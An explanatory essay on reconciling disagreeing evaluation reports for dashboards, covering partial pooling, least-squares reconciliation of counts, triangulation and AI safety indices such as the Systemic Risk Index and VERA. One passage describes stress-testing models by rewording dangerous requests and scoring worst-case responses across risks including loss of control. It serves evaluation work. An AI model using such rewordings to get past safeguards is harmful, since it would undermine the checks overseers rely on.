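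But partial pooling can also hide a real problem at a small site. If a sixth site measured a 4% slowdown with a standard error of 3, the formula would move its estimate to about zero. The slowdown could plausibly be noise or a fault that affects only that site. A dashboard that uses pooled estimates should therefore show the raw results beside them.

### Making totals add up

Counts raise a different problem, because a total should equal the sum of its parts. In another invented example, head office has recorded 100 incidents, while its three sites have counted 30, 40 and 60, which makes 130. *Least-squares reconciliation* changes every figure just enough to make them agree, and changes the least certain figures most. Each figure needs a variance to express its uncertainty. The method then finds the figures that add up with the smallest possible sum of (change² ÷ variance). For a single total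 whose sources make independent errors, the size of each change is:

change = gap × variance of the figure ÷ sum of all the variances

| | Count | Variance | Change | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 100 | 25 | +5 | 105 |
| Site 1 | 30 | 9 | −1.8 | 28.2 |
| Site 2 | 40 | 16 | −3.2 | 36.8 |
| Site 3 | 60 | 100 | −20 | 40 |

The adjusted site counts now add up to 105. This kind of adjustment goes back to a 1942 paper on national income by the economist Richard Stone and colleagues. Statisticians can calculate a country's GDP from what people earn or from what they spend, and the two totals rarely match. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2020) applied the method to forecasts of 95 Australian economic series. The reconciled forecasts were mostly more accurate than the originals, because each series contains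 some information about the others. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) extends the approach to European accounts, which also measure GDP from output.

National accounts suit this method because income and expenditure are equal by definition, whereas two incident counts should be equal only if they cover the same incidents. Head office should therefore check whether chance could explain the gap before adjusting anything. The variance of the gap is the sum of the four variances, 150, so its standard error is about 12.2. The gap of 30 is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 70 times. More likely, the sources differ in some way, such as whether they include near misses or what cutoff dates they use.

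Reconciliation assumes that each source's errors average out to zero. If one source is biased, reconciliation can make accurate figures worse. Suppose the sites' counts are right and head office's log omits 30 incidents involving contractors. The true total is 130, but reconciliation gives 105 and cuts site 3's correct count from 60 to 40. If site 3 had instead counted 30 incidents twice, head office's total of 100 would be right and site 3's true count would be 30. The reconciled figures are wrong in both cases, but they add up, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. If staff at every site leave some failures unreported, the totals can match perfectly and still be too low.

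The variances are often guesses too. If head office's variance were 100 instead of 25, the reconciled total would be 113. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) assumes an error of 5% in each historical figure, with a minimum of 10,000 people. As a safeguard, the calculation stops if it would change any year's figure by more than 10% or any month's by more than 15%. A similar rule would have stopped the incident calculation, because site 3's count fell by a third. A company could choose different limits, but it should set them before it sees the gap and keep the original counts.

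### When to keep reports apart

Some reports should not be combined because they measure different things. In 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ overall. The Systemic Risk Index, described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), gives Anthropic a B+ in one of its views. The Institute's reviewers grade how a company manages risk, while the Systemic Risk Index scores how a company's models respond to dangerous requests. A company could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, and the average of Anthropic's two grades, about a B−, wouldn't describe anything.

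Whether reports are too different to combine depends on the question. Deeks and colleagues give the example of apples and oranges, which should not be combined to learn about apples but can both contribute to a question about fruit. If head office wants to know how much staff time it will free, it could reasonably average the time saved on coding and on emails, but that average would not help a manager choose a coding tool.

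Reports should also stay apart if one has a known bias of unknown size. A precision-weighted average makes this problem worse, because large automated sources look very precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts find a success rate of 60% in a small random sample, with a standard error of 5 points, while an automated grader gives 80% over thousands of cases, with a standard error of 1 point. The weighted average is 79%, almost the same as the grader's figure alone. If the company can measure the bias in a field sample, it can correct the grader's figure. If it knows only that the grader overstates success by somewhere between 5 and 25 points, it should report a range of 55% to 75%.

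Rare, severe events need a separate line because an average hides them. If an AI scribe records a fatal dose in one of 50,000 notes, the share of notes without such an error is still 99.998%. Standard meta-analysis methods also work poorly for rare events. Deeks and colleagues explain that a study in which nobody has the event contributes nothing to an estimate of relative risk, and that some of the usual formulas divide by zero. A site with no severe errors in 1,000 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. A dashboard can list each severe event with its date, site and the staff response, next to the number of cases in which it could have happened.

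### Comparing sources with different biases

Two reports can support the same conclusion even when they should not be averaged. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines *triangulation* as integrating results from approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Meta-analysis combines similar studies on the assumption that each is unbiased, whereas triangulation assumes that every approach may be biased, so a conclusion is better supported when approaches with different biases agree on it.

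The best sources to combine are one that probably overstates the answer and one that probably understates it. If an automated grader can only be biased upward and gives a success rate of 80%, while an expert panel can only be biased downward and gives 60%, the true rate is between the two, apart from chance error. If the grader's rate were clearly below the panel's, at least one of these assumptions about bias would be wrong.

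Lawlor and colleagues require at least two approaches that address the same causal question. Researchers must also allow for differences in timing and name the main biases. They should predict the direction of each bias where they can and, ideally, find approaches with opposite biases.

METR's two studies of developers in 2026 show how hard these requirements are to meet. The trial probably understated the benefit of AI tools because it missed some of the keenest users, while the survey probably overstated it because it relied on people's impressions. Both still point towards a benefit, which is stronger evidence than either result alone, although the trial's results were also compatible with a slowdown. The studies don't quite address the same question, since the trial covered only tasks that developers submitted in advance and the survey covered all of their work. Even together, they provide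 little evidence of the benefit's size.

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when they share a bias. If users and auditors both miss subtle errors, their agreement that a system rarely fails shows only that obvious failures are rare. Lawlor and colleagues' definition also excludes multiple statistical analyses of the same data, because faults in the data affect all of them. The check on Waymo by the insurers' institute has some of the same weakness, because it relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

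Organisations can plan what evidence to collect instead of comparing whatever data they happen to have. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance and running them together. A hospital introducing an AI scribe could plan a random audit of notes and a survey of patients. The audit would measure errors directly but might miss what was said aloud. Patients know what they said, but not whether the medical details are right.

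### What a dashboard should show

A dashboard can show disagreement in a few lines. The following entries are invented and describe the assistant at the five sites.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Average and range | 5% of working time saved; sites range from 2% to 11% |
| New site | Anything from 7% slower to 17% faster |
| Worst group | Night staff, 1% slower (40 people, margin of 4 points) |
| Coverage | 5 of 12 sites, with 60% of users |
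| Date and version | June 2026, version 3.2 |
| Unresolved conflict | Head office has 100 incidents and the sites have 130; the safety team is checking |
| Records | Each site's results, method and contact person |

The row for a new site is the easiest to omit. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, point out that the usual charts of trial results show the uncertainty of the average but not how much the true effects vary between trials. A chart could include a short bar for the average and a longer one for a new site, with labels explaining the difference.

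The worst group's result should be shown with its sample size and margin of error, because some group will rank last even when there is no real difference between them. If 20 groups all have a true success rate of 90% and each contributes 50 cases, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 82% by chance alone. Partial pooling helps distinguish chance from a real problem, but the raw result should still be visible.

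Coverage matters because the missing sites may be the ones where the assistant worked badly and staff stopped using it. Readers can use the date and version to check whether a complaint is about the same software as the score.

When someone questions a score, it matters how easily they can reach the records behind it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a review at the French bank BNP Paribas in which someone asked which tests were behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log for ten responses. The bank's new dashboard, also called VERA, lets a reviewer open a score to see the benchmarks and a sample response, and every exported document identifies the test run it came from. The dashboard also lists failed requirements first.

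VERA's headline gauge shows why such details belong close to the main number. It combines four scores, for cyber resilience, toxicity, privacy and robustness. In a test of four models, all got a perfect robustness score because the software had used a simpler substitute for the full test. Their privacy scores were also identical, because that check scanned a set of documents and not the model. These two scores make up 40% of the gauge but could not distinguish the models. Mistral 7B came first with 67.0 out of 100, although it had the worst toxicity score. VERA marks the substitute test in its detailed table, but someone who reads only the gauge won't see the warning.

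### The dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

The Systemic Risk Index lets readers change how it combines results. It is hosted by the research group EuroSafeAI and is not an official EU product. It sorts 19 public benchmarks into the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The September 2026 version covers 18 models and 1,188 test items.

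Emmerson and colleagues test each item in its published form but leave that result out of the score, because models may have seen the item in training. They then change the item's wording, tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in an invented workplace with documents and a conversation history. Readers can view either the average result or the worst case, which keeps only the lowest score for each item.

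| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Scores for all 18 models fall by 14 to 37 points. Qwen, Gemma and Llama look the same on average, but Llama is much less consistent. A company whose users may try several wordings of a dangerous request would have good reason to avoid Llama.

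However, some fall is inevitable. If a model failed 10% of the time, at random, on each of five versions of every item, its average would be 90 but its worst-case score would be about 59. Adding more versions would lower the worst-case score further, even with the same model. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much weakness the average concealed, although models that faced the same versions can still be compared. A human checker also judged that only 83% of 96 sampled rewrites tested the same harm as the original item, and for manipulation items the figure was 67%. Some low scores may therefore reflect a changed question.

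A slider also controls how much a model's capability counts against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and w is the weight the reader chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, while a weaker one has 60 and 20. The strong model leads 80 to 60 when w is 0, but the weaker one overtakes it when w is about 0.38 and leads by about 69 to 63 when w is 0.5. When w is 1, the safety score has no effect.

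The slider makes visible a value judgement about how much more dangerous a lapse is when the model is capable. But it gives readers no basis for choosing a weight, and an interested party could pick whichever weight favours its own model. Printing the range of weights over which each model ranks first would help.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score meant, and 15 that the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings, but only 10 that they understood what the score did not represent. The volunteers were a convenience sample and nobody tested their understanding, so these figures may be too favourable.

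### Putting disagreement into words

Some disagreements can't be shown as numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of over 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, instead of averaging the forecasts into a single path. It also gives possible causes, such as shortages of data or energy for a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research for an acceleration.

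They handle jobs similarly. Computer Weekly reports that they present the view that new jobs will offset losses alongside the view that widespread adoption would significantly reduce employment and wages. Presenting both views is fairer than reporting a middle position that nobody holds, but readers can't tell from "some" and "others" whether the experts are evenly split or one side is a small minority. Where people have voted or given forecasts, a dashboard should include the numbers.

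Bengio and colleagues separate whether something happens from how often it happens. They describe AI-generated scams and blackmail as well documented but note that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. A hospital could describe wrong doses in AI-written notes the same way on its dashboard when it has confirmed cases but no random audit. According to a disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues' report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so readers shouldn't assume that all 100 experts endorse every sentence.

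*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to summarise points on which researchers agree. This is useful to a government deciding which research to fund, but a reader could easily conclude that researchers disagree about little. A dashboard that shows only reconciled figures can give the same impression.

### What does a fuller display cost?

A manager with ten minutes may ignore a page full of ranges. The hospital boards that received 60 to 100 pages of safety data had specialist committees to read them, but most software buyers have no such committees.

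The bank's study of VERA provides some evidence that summarising helps. Ten employees answered six questions about a model's test results from the raw files, and then six similar ones using the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 out of 60 to 42. The typical time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30, though that could be due to chance. But the dashboard grouped benchmarks by requirement, and when employees had to count how many benchmarks had been run, correct answers fell from seven out of ten to three. This fall could also be due to chance, but it matches the Systemic Risk Index's survey, in which people understood the score better than its limits.

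Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. VERA is meant for compliance and risk staff, but nine of the ten participants were AI researchers and none was known to work in either field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* raises the possibility that users would ignore even well-calibrated uncertainty margins when they make decisions.

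A reasonable compromise is to lead with the figure the decision requires and add a warning only if the disagreement could change that decision. The rest can be one click away. Suppose the assistant with the 5% average saving pays for itself at 2%. A head office that must buy it for all sites or none can start from the average, since gains at some sites will offset losses at others. The manager of a new site can't rely on that, because about one site in five would save less than 2% under the same bell curve as before. That manager's dashboard should include a warning to run a trial before buying.
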